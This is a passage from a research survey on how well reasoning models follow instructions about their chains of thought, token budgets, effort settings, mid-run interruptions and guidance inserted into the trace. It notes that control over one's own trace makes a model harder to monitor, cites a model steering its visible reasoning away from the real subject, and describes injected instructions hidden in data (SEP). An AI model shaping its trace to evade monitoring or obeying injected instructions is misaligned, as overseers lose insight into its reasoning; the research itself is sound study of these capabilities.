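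Rewording the prompt to say exactly where the reasoning should go made no significant difference in the three models tested. Kwon and colleagues got a larger effect by telling the model when its trace had broken the instruction and letting it answer again. This raised compliance by an average of 16.6 points, though no model reached 45%. The gain is hard to interpret because only failed runs got a second attempt, so the score could not fall, and a second attempt without feedback would probably have fixed some failures too. Second traces were also often shorter, which satisfies a word limit even if the model disregards it.

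Training on compliant traces also raised compliance, but it lowered accuracy. Kwon and colleagues edited traces from GPT-OSS-20B to obey the instructions, using fixed rules for capitals, commas, JSON and disclaimers, and GPT-4o for language and length. They then trained the same model on the edited traces. After 238 examples, overall compliance had risen from 11% to 27%, and accuracy had fallen from 77% to 73%. Compliance rose from 0% to 35% for capitals, from 0% to 14% for the disclaimer, and from 0% to 9% for JSON. Compliance with word limits fell at first, but after another 715 examples it reached 38%. By then overall compliance had reached 44%, and accuracy had fallen to 68%.

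### Long reasoning and instructions about the answer

A long trace can also interfere with an instruction that concerns only the answer, because the trace comes between the instruction and the answer. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025; published at ACL 2026) introduced a test called MathIF, which has 420 mathematics prompts and 15 constraints that a program can check. The constraints cover length, wording (required or forbidden keywords, or a given language), format (bullet points, capitals, no commas) and fixed openings or endings. A third of the prompts carry one constraint, a third two and a third three.

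MathIF almost certainly checks only the answer, not the reasoning trace. Fu and colleagues don't say this explicitly, but their constraints refer to "your answer" or "your response", and they attribute failures to the distance between the instruction and the final answer. Kwon and colleagues also group it with studies of the main response. A low MathIF score therefore doesn't show whether a model can follow instructions inside its trace.

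A few of the models write no separate trace, so the checker presumably covers their reasoning too. These models generally did worse than others of similar size. Fu and colleagues suggest that separating reasoning from answer helps a model comply, but these models may have done worse simply because the constraint applied to more of their text.

The strict score counts a prompt as passed only if the output meets every constraint, and the lenient score is the share of constraints met. An output that meets two of three constraints gets a strict score of 0 and a lenient score of 67%. Of 23 models, Qwen3-14B had the best strict score, 50.71%, with a lenient score of 67.06%. It complied with 63.57% of single-constraint prompts, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 57.3% that Kwon and colleagues found for answers. Most models also solved fewer problems when given constraints. Qwen3-14B's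 accuracy fell from 71.43% to 64.29%.

Fu and colleagues sorted the outputs of three models by trace length and found that compliance declined as traces grew longer. Problem difficulty could explain this decline, since harder problems tend to need longer traces and compliance was much lower on them. Qwen3-14B's strict score, for example, was 71.11% on GSM8K and 20.00% on AIME. Fu and colleagues therefore also lengthened traces directly, by adding the word "Wait" each time a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was about to finish its trace on a GSM8K problem. The lenient score fell steadily as the number of additions rose from two to eight.

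They also trained that small model further by reinforcement learning, with different caps on output length. With a cap of about 1,000 tokens, its strict score was 19.05% and its average on harder mathematics tests was 28.73%. With a cap of about 8,000 tokens, the figures were 14.29% and 39.82%. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with "Wait", because the strict scores differ by 20 prompts out of 420 and the two caps in between gave nearly equal scores.

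Repeating the instruction near the end of the trace raised Qwen3-32B's strict score from 43.81% to 59.29%, as expected if distance is the problem, but its accuracy fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. Repeating the instruction there requires writing into the trace, which an ordinary user cannot do.

Training a model to reason may make it worse at following instructions. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on long traces from another model and then with reinforcement learning. Its average score on mathematics tests rose from 13.59% to 32.82%, but its strict score on MathIF fell from 15.95% to 7.62%. The effect was much smaller in two models already specialised in mathematics, but their strict scores were under 10% to begin with.

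### Newer models and the first word of the trace

Models released in 2026 can follow such instructions much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on CoT-Control, the test introduced in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*. CoT-Control follows the same protocol as ReasonIF, with instructions such as avoiding certain keywords, using only lowercase letters or adding a given word to every sentence. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction.

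Long reasoning traces are harder to control, so a model could score well just by writing very little. OpenAI therefore compares traces of similar length. This comparison is still imperfect because traces of equal length from different models may come from different problems.

In one example from the system card, the three models were told to alternate upper and lower case throughout the trace of a physics problem, without mentioning the rule. GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace on whether and how to comply, and reasoned in ordinary text. GPT-5.6 Sol eventually switched from prose to a bare formula, apparently to avoid letters altogether. Astra alternated case from the first word to the last. All three chose the right answer, so accuracy alone would not have revealed any difference.

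Developers also treat this ability as a risk, because a model that can shape its own trace is harder to monitor.

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) tested models on eight instructions about how to reason: three to add something to each sentence, three to change the style (capitals, Spanish, or "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits) and two to leave something out. Compliance averaged 7.8% in Qwen3-32B and 2.9% in OLMo-3.1-32B. The newer GLM-5.2 reached 50.0%, or 64.4% when the conversation already contained an example of compliant reasoning.

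Qwen3-32B begins almost every trace with "Okay". The probability of that opening token is 99.89% without an instruction and 99.40% with one. OLMo is nearly as predictable. A trace that must be in capitals therefore usually breaks the rule with its first word. The instruction raised the probability of opening tokens that would comply, but their combined probability still averaged less than 0.25%, so the model almost never began with one.

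Van Deventer and colleagues then banned "Okay" and "Alright" as the first token and let the model continue freely. Average compliance rose to 25.4% in Qwen3-32B and 22.5% in OLMo. Adding an example of compliant reasoning to the prompt raised it further, to 49.0% and 37.4%. For capitals, Qwen3-32B scored 77.5% with both the ban and the example, but near zero with the example alone. Supplying just one compliant opening token also raised compliance substantially.

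These results change the likely meaning of the zeros in ReasonIF. A model that never writes its trace in capitals may be able to continue a trace in capitals but rarely start one. An operator who can't change the first token still faces the failure, but it is weak evidence of what the model could do with a different opening.

### From format to method

Operators rarely care whether a trace is in capitals and are more likely to want a particular method, such as checking the units first, trying a proof by contradiction, or subtracting before multiplying. A model that cannot obey a simple rule about commas may still obey a harder one about method.

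This inference has some merit because both kinds of instruction appear in the prompt. If long traces and hard problems weaken one kind, they may well weaken the other.

But the failure at the first token does not obviously carry over to instructions about method. A trace that opens with "Okay, let's see" has already broken an instruction to think in capitals, but it can still become a proof by contradiction. The model also sometimes chooses many of these methods by itself, so the instruction only has to make a familiar kind of trace more likely. The model almost never writes a trace in capitals.

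Compliance with one kind of formal instruction doesn't even predict compliance with another kind. Van Deventer and colleagues ranked 12 models on each of eight instructions and correlated the rankings. The average correlation was 0.61 among the six instructions to add or restyle text, and the two instructions to leave something out correlated at 0.74. Between the two groups, the average was −0.29. With 12 models, the negative sign may not mean much, but a strong positive correlation looks unlikely. If a model's score for writing in capitals can't predict whether it will avoid a word, that score is poor evidence of whether it will adopt a method of reasoning.

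In *Control-R*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer to controlling the reasoning itself. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to take 11 ratings from 0 to 9 along with each question. Five describe how the model searches for a solution: depth, breadth, detecting errors, correcting them and switching strategy. The other six describe quality, including correctness, efficiency and clarity. For the training data, GPT-4o rated existing traces from DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models on this scale. The ratings were added to the questions as a line of text, and the model was trained to reproduce the traces. An operator can then ask for, say, a search depth of 9.

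With all ratings at 9, the trained model solved 70.0% of AIME 2024, 93.2% of MATH500 (a set of 500 mathematics problems) and 61.1% of GPQA-Diamond. Those were competitive scores for a model of its size at the time. Whether the ratings steer anything is less clear:

| Ratings | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 6.67% | 3.2% |
| All 0 | 63.3% | 91.4% |
| All 5 | 63.3% | 91.8% |
| All 9 | 70.0% | 93.2% |

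AIME 2024 has 30 problems and the model answered each once, so the gain from 63.3% to 70.0% amounts to two problems. On MATH500, accuracy changed by 1.8 points across the whole range of ratings from 0 to 9. One of the ratings is correctness, where 0 means major errors and a wrong conclusion. A model that followed the ratings should have failed most problems at 0, but this one solved over 91% of MATH500. The training data may explain why, because Zhang and colleagues discarded wrong solutions from the parts of the data they sampled themselves, which would leave few examples with a low correctness rating.

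Leaving out the ratings reduced the score to 3.2%, below the 81.6% the model scored before training. The line of ratings therefore seems to enable competent reasoning more than it adjusts how the model reasons. The comparison also scores only the answers, so it can't show whether a higher rating for depth produced a deeper search, which is what an operator would want to know.

Some evidence suggests that newer models can follow an instruction about the content of their reasoning. In another of its examples, OpenAI asked models which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and instructed them to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote William Clark's name in their traces. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. However, this is a favourable case, because the model only has to recall a fact and does not need to work anything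 out in its trace.

ReasonIF's protocol, with a different check, could directly test whether a model uses the method it is told to use. In the duck problem, the model might normally add the eggs the woman eats and bakes (3 + 4 = 7) and subtract the total from 16. An instruction could ask it to subtract the eaten eggs first and the baked ones second. If the model complies, its trace should contain 16 − 3 = 13 and 13 − 4 = 9, and a program can look for the 13. The baseline would be how often 13 appears without the instruction. For methods that don't produce such a number, another language model would have to judge the trace.

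Instructions about method can also be wrong. For example, a user might tell the model to multiply all 16 eggs by $2 and then subtract 3 and 4, which gives the wrong answer of 25. An experimenter could measure selectivity by giving both right and wrong instructions. Tests of capitals or commas can't measure it because those instructions don't lead the model towards a right or a wrong solution.

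## Limits on thinking time and messages sent while the model thinks

The length of a model's thinking is easier to check than its method, because a program can count tokens. ReasonIF recorded only whether a trace stayed under its word limit, but experiments on length also measure how far a model misses the target and how the limit affects its accuracy.

### Control, scaling and performance in s1

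Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with traces from a Gemini model and called the result s1-32B. They ran it on a whole benchmark several times, with a different allowance of thinking tokens each time, and proposed three measures for comparing methods of setting that allowance. If A is the set of evaluations and a is the number of thinking tokens that one of them used, then

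Control = (1/|A|) · Σ I(aₘᵢₙ ≤ a ≤ aₘₐₓ)

The indicator I is 1 if an evaluation's token count lies within the bounds and 0 if it doesn't, so control is the share of evaluations that stayed within them. Usually there is only an upper bound. Each evaluation's token count is an average over all the problems in the benchmark, so a model could exceed the limit on some problems without lowering its control score.

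The other two measures use f(a), the accuracy reached with a tokens:

Scaling = the average of (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a) over all pairs with b > a

Performance = the highest f(a)

Suppose a model scores 30% with 2,000 tokens, 40% with 4,000 and 44% with 8,000. The slopes between the three pairs of scores are 5, 1 and 2.3 percentage points per thousand tokens. Scaling is their average, about 2.8, and performance is 44%.

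The s1 paper's own method, budget forcing, needs software that monitors the trace as it grows. If the token count reaches the maximum, the software adds the marker that ends the thinking, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer from what it has written so far. To prolong a trace, the software blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait" instead. In one example, s1-32B counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets 2 and starts to end its thinking. After "Wait" is added, it rereads the question and gets 3.

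*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes how the software can force the model to output the marker. The model gives every possible next token a raw score, and the software sets every score except the marker's to minus infinity, so the model can only output the marker.

Muennighoff and colleagues compared budget forcing with several alternatives on AIME 2024:

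| Method | Control | Scaling | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 15 | 56.7% |
| Token limit stated in the prompt | 40% | −24 | 40.0% |
| The same, plus budget forcing | 100% | 13 | 40.0% |
| Limit on the number of steps, stated in the prompt | 60% | 3 | 36.7% |
| Prompt to think briefly or at length | 50% | 25 | 36.7% |
| Resampling until the trace is short enough | 100% | −35 | 40.0% |

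Budget forcing scores 100% because software enforces the limit, and it would do so with any model. The lower scores do reflect the model's behavior, but they rest on very few evaluations, since 40% is two out of five and 50% is one out of two. Even after training on the task, s1-32B could not reliably count its own tokens. It got around the step limit, which assumed about 100 tokens per step, by writing many short steps when the limit was high and a few long ones when it was low, so the total length hardly changed.

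Resampling has perfect control but the worst scaling. Muennighoff and colleagues drew new traces until one fit the limit, which took an average of 655 attempts per problem at 3,500 tokens. Accuracy fell as they relaxed the limit. They suggest that short traces tend to come from the model taking the right approach from the start, while long ones often contain mistakes and backtracking. A negative correlation between length and accuracy in unforced traces therefore doesn't mean that cutting a trace short would improve accuracy.

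The evidence that adding "Wait" improves answers is weak. Without "Wait", s1-32B scored 50.0% on AIME 2024. Adding it twice raised the score to 53.3%, and the best result with budget forcing was 56.7%, two more problems out of 30 than the model solved without it. Adding "Wait" twice left MATH500 at 93.0% and raised GPQA-Diamond from 57.6% to 59.6%, but "Hmm" and "Alternatively" did equally well on GPQA-Diamond. The gains levelled off by six additions, and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

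Guojun Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, attributes most of the rise in accuracy with thinking time to the method's practice of cutting traces short. This lowers accuracy below what the model would reach without a limit, so loosening the limit mostly restores lost accuracy. Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, by contrast, learn to write longer traces that raise their accuracy above its earlier best.

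### Training a model to meet a requested length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained the model itself to keep to a length. They started from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small reasoning model, and added a sentence such as "Think for 1,200 tokens" to each mathematics problem, with targets drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. Reinforcement learning then rewarded each output by

reward = I(correct) − α · |n\* − n|

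where n\* is the requested length, n is the length of the output, and α is 0.0003. A correct answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, while a wrong answer of exactly the right length earns 0. Correctness therefore outweighs length unless the output misses by more than about 3,300 tokens. This version is called L1-Exact.

A second version, L1-Max, treats the request as an upper limit:

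reward = I(correct) · clip(α · (n\* − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1. With the same α, a correct answer earns a reward of 0.5 at the limit, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens shorter and 0.2 if it is 1,000 tokens longer. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length. The model therefore earns more reward by stopping early on easy problems, and a correct answer slightly over the limit still earns more than a wrong one within it.

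Aggarwal and Welleck tested targets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens and calculated the length error as

length error = (average n − n\*) / n\*

This average can hide large misses. If the target is 1,000 tokens and half the outputs have 500 while the other half have 1,500, the length error is zero. The root-mean-square error squares the individual misses before averaging so that they can't cancel, and it would be 50% in this example. The table gives both errors for L1-Exact, before and after 500 further steps of training.

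| Type of question | Mean error | Root-mean-square error | Mean error, more training | Root-mean-square error, more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| General reasoning | 21.2% | 31.4% | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| General knowledge | 40.5% | 42.6% | 23.6% | 33.5% |

On mathematics, the often-quoted error is 3%, but typical misses are about 18%. The larger errors on general knowledge occurred mainly at high length targets, where the questions gave the model little to think about. The extra training made lengths more precise but slightly reduced accuracy at the longest budgets.

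Accuracy rose by roughly equal amounts each time the length doubled. On AIME 2025, L1-Exact scored 12.3% with a 1,024-token budget and 22.5% in the main test, which presumably used the longest budget. A version of the starting model trained with a 4,000-token context but no length targets scored 25.4%. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 beat budget forcing on the same starting model by 20 to 25 points, because it had learned to finish an argument within the limit, whereas budget forcing often cut the argument off.

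Aggarwal and Welleck use a problem whose answer is 540 to show how a short token budget can lead to a wrong answer. With 512 tokens, L1-Exact set the problem up well enough but added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600, which is 100,000 too high, and answered 625.6. With 3,600 tokens, it got the sum right and checked the square root. Two runs are too few to show that length made the difference, but words associated with self-correction were about twice as frequent in outputs of 4,096 tokens as in outputs of 512.

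At least one developer has adopted the method. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with the exact reward followed by about 100 with the maximum reward, using limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

### Token budgets and effort settings in newer models

Models without this kind of training still follow a stated budget poorly. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on GSM8K problems when asked for 256, a length error of +69%, and 735 when asked for 1,024, an error of −28%. Quadrupling the budget did raise the length by 70%, but both models in the test drifted towards a length that depended on the problem. Accuracy was flat across budgets, but GSM8K is easy for these models, so a larger budget might still help on problems that need long traces.

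*Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) likewise found that models did not reliably keep to a stated budget, and instead cut their thinking off at points from 0 to 28,000 tokens. For most models, accuracy rose sharply over the first few thousand tokens and then began to level off, but no single budget suited every model, and in some combinations of model and task, more reasoning lowered accuracy.

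Models also vary a lot in how many tokens they use with effectively no limit. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports averages from 4,844 for Gemini-3-Flash to 18,099 for Qwen-3.6-Plus. Under tight limits, the models that normally wrote less tended to lose less accuracy. A test that gives every model 4,000 tokens therefore partly measures how verbose the model is.

Many commercial interfaces offer an effort setting, with labels such as "low" and "high", instead of a token count. The operator can't calculate a length error for these settings, because "high" doesn't specify a length. The operator can instead check whether a higher setting produces more tokens and whether it produces better answers.

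Results on the first check depend on the task. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), a test of ambiguous words such as "this" and "here", average reasoning length never fell as effort rose. But the highest average was 1,076 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7,611 for GPT-5.2, so the same effort label can produce very different amounts of reasoning. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found almost no change in length between low and high effort on arithmetic, and modest changes on tasks with longer traces. It interprets the setting as an upper limit that the model often doesn't reach. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 5 answered forced-choice questions with visible thinking in none of 720 runs at low or medium effort and in 24 of 720 at high effort, and the distribution of its answers barely changed.

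At high effort, a model can also reach its output limit before it finishes answering. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort used 30,000 to 61,000 tokens on a single call in a guessing game, and ran out of its 64,000-token output limit before completing the visible answer. The experimenters ran it at medium effort instead, and it outperformed the two other models, which ran at high effort.

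*CLASHarness* (2026) measured whether raising effort improved results when models operated a computer. Going from low to high effort helped five of ten models, made no significant difference to four and harmed one. The score of the harmed model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it looped until it reached the 20-step limit. Across the ten models, those that reasoned more per round tended to pass less often, with a correlation of about −0.70. Lowering effort because of that correlation would be a mistake for the five models that benefited from more effort. As with resampled traces in s1, comparing runs that happen to differ in length gives a different result from deliberately changing the length.

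### The right length with the wrong reasoning

Adding filler can produce a perfect length score. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes a procedure that keeps adding "Wait" until the trace contains exactly the requested number of tokens, then lets the model answer. In the duck problem, a model might reach $18 after 60 tokens and use the remaining 440 to check the sum, change its answer to $20 or repeat a sentence. The length error would be zero in each case. A trace that began with 3 + 4 = 6 and never corrected it could also hit the target exactly.

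Larger budgets don't necessarily change the reasoning either. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) gave four models thinking budgets from 256 to 16,384 tokens on questions in which a practical constraint either applied or had been removed. The models tended to apply the constraint in both cases, and with a budget of 256 they answered at most 22% of questions correctly when it had been removed. Turning thinking on raised Claude Opus 4.6's score for this bias from 0.28 to 0.85, but across the four budgets the score varied by no more than 0.05 in any model. Some of the larger budgets may have gone unused, so this is evidence about raising a limit rather than forcing longer traces.

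### Stopping a run or changing the problem halfway

A model can plan for a budget set in advance, but an impatient user interrupts without warning. Wu and colleagues tested such interruptions on school and competition mathematics (GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME) and on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Their main models were Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. They let a model write its whole trace, then cut the trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, inserted the interruption and had the model continue. They measured the accuracy of the new answer and counted all the tokens after the cut, including those in the answer.

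For a hard interrupt, Wu and colleagues either closed the thinking or closed it and also opened the answer in the required format. Accuracy mostly rose the later they cut, as a user would hope from a model that can stop at any time. But early cuts on hard problems made the answers longer, sometimes ten times as long as after a full trace, because the models kept reasoning there. In programming tasks, they reasoned in the code comments. The researchers call this *reasoning leakage*. A test that counts only thinking tokens would record a short run, although the user had waited and paid for a long one. The same problem affects any budget-forcing score that leaves out the answer.

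A soft interrupt, such as "Please answer faster", shortened the output of Qwen and GPT-OSS but had little effect on Magistral's. When the message came near the end of a trace, a model sometimes used more tokens considering it than it would have needed to finish. Accuracy stayed about the same on easy problems. On AIME and LiveCodeBench it fell by up to 30% in some cases, mostly because of what Wu and colleagues call *panic*, in which the model stops thinking almost at once and gives a wrong answer. They counted a run as panic if the model closed its thinking after using less than 1% of the remaining context.

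Teaching a model to reason briefly did not solve these problems. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with Chain of Draft, a method that has the model write compact notes. When they asked the model to hurry 30% of the way through an AIME reasoning trace, panic occurred in 13.1% of runs with Chain of Draft and 3.8% without it.

To test updates, they changed a condition in each problem and later sent a correction that restored the original. The right answer was the known answer to the original problem, which a model was meant to reach only by using the correction. But a model might instead remember the answer to a famous problem. To check for this, they gave models the altered problems without any correction, and their answers almost never matched the original ones.

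Late updates reduced accuracy the most, by up to 60%. Self-doubt about the update caused most of these errors. It was more common in mathematics than in programming, and rare in GPT-OSS. Wu and colleagues added a few sentences after the update, in the model's voice, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the accuracy loss on GSM8K and MATH-500 and reduced it on AIME and LiveCodeBench. Sending the update as a new user message worked slightly less well than putting it in the trace with these sentences. In most cases the interrupted run, including the part before the update, still used fewer tokens than starting again.

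Every update in this experiment was correct and necessary, so the results can't yield a selectivity score. The added sentences would probably also make a false update more convincing. Some of the apparent self-doubt might be a useful defence where other people can send messages to the model.

### Redirecting a search or a web task

An agent is a model that acts through software, for example by searching or clicking, and a user may want to redirect it between actions. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built a test called InterruptBench from 165 tasks on simulated websites. A message arrives after 60% of the actions the agent took in an uninterrupted run, and adds a requirement, corrects a mistake in the request or withdraws a detail. They then plot a success curve:

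SR(k) = the share of tasks completed within k actions after the message

Most of the improvement came within about ten actions. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of tasks within 30 actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 44% and Mistral-Large-3 about 23%.

In the uninterrupted baseline runs, the agent never receives the missing information, but the scorer still judges it by the final request. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 22 of 165 such runs and in 91 of 165 with the message, a control effect of 42 points. The message helped, but to measure how much the interruption reduced success, the experimenters would also have to run the agent with the complete request from the start. Without that comparison, the 74 failures in runs with the message could be due to its late arrival or to the difficulty of the tasks.

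One failed run does show a problem specific to interruptions. The agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user specified a different starting point. It acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the map's form, so it reported times for the wrong route. In a successful run, the agent changed the form and recalculated. An agent therefore has to correct its earlier actions as well as its plans, while a model working only in text can avoid having to correct earlier actions.

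*SteerSearch* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison that InterruptBench lacks. It takes questions that require several linked facts and splits each into a series of messages that arrive while the model is searching. For example, a user might ask which team Louis Dunbar played for and then, once the model has found the Harlem Globetrotters, ask how many countries the team has played in. A model that had learned to search only with questions that stayed fixed often found the evidence for the new question but answered the old one, an error the paper calls *answer-target anchoring*.

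With this conventional training, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 33.9% on the four sets of original questions and 11.1% when the same questions arrived in pieces. Qwen3-4B's average fell only from 41.5% to 36.6%. Training with interruptions raised the two models' scores on the questions in pieces to 31.3% and 44.6%, respectively, with no loss on ordinary questions. Both models are small, and the difference between them suggests that the size of the problem can vary greatly between models. Thakur and colleagues tested only messages the model should follow.

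### Products that accept messages during a run

Several products now let users send messages while the model works. TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT* describes an "Update" button for adding context, aimed mainly at slow modes such as Deep Research. Replit's *message queue* documentation distinguishes "steer", which sends a message to the agent's current turn, from "queue", which holds it for the next turn. GitHub offers developers the same choice.

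According to documentation from OpenAI and GitHub, a steering message doesn't necessarily take effect immediately. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* describes a feature that works with the GPT-6 family but not with earlier models. The interface reports a message as accepted once it is queued. The server then finishes the current piece of output and any of its own tools already running before it starts a new response that includes the message. It doesn't undo earlier actions. GitHub's *steering and queueing* page describes delivery as "best-effort". The software adds the message before the next call to the model, or moves it to the following turn if the current one ends first. The page also warns that sending several steering messages in quick succession can make the results worse.

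None of this documentation reports how often a model acts on a message, so it is evidence that the feature exists but not that it works. The forum post *A practical Codex app Steer workflow* describes one user's experience with one version of OpenAI's coding app, in which the "Steer" function seemed to let the current response finish before applying the message.

The delay also makes these products harder to test. Wu and colleagues knew the exact token at which their update entered the trace, but a user of a commercial interface knows only when they pressed "send". If a model finishes a calculation with the old number of eggs, it may have ignored the update or not yet received it. An experimenter would need to record when the message reached the model and assess only what the model did after that.

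## Guiding text written into the trace

An operator who controls the software that runs the model can choose the exact token at which a message enters the trace. Suppose a model working on the duck problem has just written 3 + 4 = 7. The software halts generation, adds a sentence such as "I should count the eggs she sells before I use the price", and has the model continue from the prompt and the extended trace until it reaches an answer. To replace a passage, the software deletes the trace from the start of that passage onward, writes the new text there and lets the model continue.

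This section covers inserted guidance, such as a reminder or a changed fact. Partial solutions from a stronger model raise separate questions because they complete part of the task for the model.

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* describes the procedure as a function that reads the prompt x and the trace so far, and returns either nothing or a new partial trace r̃:

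intervene(x, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁) = no change, or r̃

In the simplest version, the software checks whether the trace ends with one of a few trigger strings and, if so, adds a fixed sentence. The trigger can be the marker that opens the trace, so that the model reads the sentence before it starts to reason, or the marker that closes it, so that the sentence can prompt a final check before the answer. Words such as "wait" and "Hmm" can also be triggers, since they tend to appear where the model is reconsidering.

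Anyone testing such a method has to choose the wording, position, and number of insertions, and whether a detector decides when to insert. These choices are hard to vary one at a time because a detector that fires often also adds more text, and an early insertion has more of the trace left to influence.

### Reminders at the start of the trace

Thinking Intervention mostly inserted one sentence at the start of the trace. It tested instruction following on IFEval, a set of about 500 prompts with requirements that a program can check. GPT-4o wrote a reminder for each prompt. For a prompt that asks for an itinerary without commas, the reminder was "Ensure the answer does not use any commas". The paper compared adding the reminder to the prompt, inserting it into the trace with "I should" in front, and doing both. The table gives the percentage of answers that met every requirement, for five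 models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and for QwQ-32B.

| Model | No reminder | In the prompt | In the trace | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 55.1 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 62.9 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 70.4 | 72.8 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 70.4 | 75.2 | 77.1 | 77.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.3 | 81.3 | 82.3 | 82.4 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 56.6 | 62.9 | 65.4 | 66.2 |
| R1-Llama-70B | 79.9 | 82.1 | 80.4 | 82.4 |

The abstract of *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* reports a gain of up to 6.7%, which compares R1-Qwen-32B with a reminder in the trace to the same model with no reminder. Averaged over the six models, a reminder in the trace added 5.0 points and one in the prompt added 3.9. Most of the gain therefore comes from having a reminder at all, and putting it in the trace instead of the prompt adds only about one point, or five test prompts. For R1-Llama-70B, the reminder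 worked better in the prompt.

Reminders about length gave similarly mixed results on 500 mathematics problems. Asking R1-Qwen-14B in the prompt to solve a problem "without thinking too much" shortened its average trace from 3,281 tokens to 2,836. Inserting a similar sentence in the trace shortened it to 2,494, and doing both shortened it to 2,043, while accuracy stayed within a point. QwQ-32B's average trace shortened more with the prompt instruction (from 3,926 tokens to 3,454) than with the inserted sentence (to 3,781).

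The gains were larger on SEP, which tests whether a model can tell its instructions from the data it is working on. In one example, the task is to summarise meeting notes, and the notes contain the line "Tell me what a book is primarily made of". The model should ignore that line in the notes but obey it if the user puts it in the task. SEP measures both, so the difference between the two rates works like selectivity. These are the figures for R1-Qwen-32B on 500 examples:

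| Reminder | Obeyed in the task | Obeyed in the data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 65.2% | 27.6 |
| In the prompt | 92.0% | 53.8% | 38.2 |
| In the trace | 91.6% | 49.8% | 41.8 |
| Both | 91.4% | 33.6% | 57.8 |

Here the insertion clearly improves on a good prompt without making the model less likely to follow its real task. Used alone, the insertion was not always better than a reminder in the prompt. QwQ-32B ignored 36.2% of the stray instructions with the prompt reminder and 31.4% with the insertion. The prompt reminder was four sentences long and the insertion was one, with different wording, so the difference in results may not be due to placement alone.

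The safety test used XSTest, which has 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Without any inserted text, the R1-Qwen models refused fewer than 20% of the unsafe requests. Inserting "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" raised the refusal rate by more than 40 percentage points. The share of safe requests answered fell by less than 2 points for the two larger models and by more for the 7B model. The inserted sentence doesn't mention danger or refusal, but it closely matches the opening of a safety prompt that Meta wrote for Llama-2, so the models may have learned to associate it with refusing.

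The wording and position of the inserted text affected both refusal of unsafe requests and compliance with safe ones. A longer sentence telling R1-Qwen-32B to check whether the request was dangerous raised refusals of unsafe requests by about 10 points but lowered compliance with safe ones by over 10 points. With a safety reminder in the prompt as well, the model refused about 70% of unsafe requests when the text was inserted at the start of the trace, and about 50% when it was inserted later. Writing "you are" instead of "I am" made little difference.

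The paper explains these gains through attention. Its attention maps from a safety test show that later reasoning attends more to a sentence inserted in the trace than to guidance in the prompt. This mechanism is plausible, but a high attention weight doesn't prove that a sentence changed the outcome. The mechanism also doesn't explain why R1-Llama-70B did better on IFEval with the reminder in its prompt. A stronger test would be to block attention to the inserted sentence and check whether the gain disappears.

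### Changing a fact partway through

A general reminder can go at the start, but a changed fact matters only at the step that uses it. In *Can We Steer Reasoning Direction by Thinking Intervention?*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025) looked for the best place to insert such a fact. One of their questions asks who heads the government of the country that the Volvo 850 comes from. The inserted fact is that Volvo Cars was created in Italy, so the model should answer Giorgia Meloni instead of Ulf Kristersson. Their test set, MQuAKE-3K, has 9,000 such questions, each requiring a chain of two to four facts, at least one of them changed.

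The researchers tried inserting the changed fact at seven fixed positions, from the beginning of the trace to its end. They also had the software watch for the name that begins the changed fact ("Volvo Cars") and insert the fact at the first mention, the last mention, or every mention. A response passed if it contained the new final answer and not the old one.

In all eight models, inserting new facts into the trace beat stating them only in the prompt, by 6.8 to 20.2 points. The edited traces came from runs whose prompts already contained those facts, so the insertion gave the model no new information but repeated a fact near where the model would use it.

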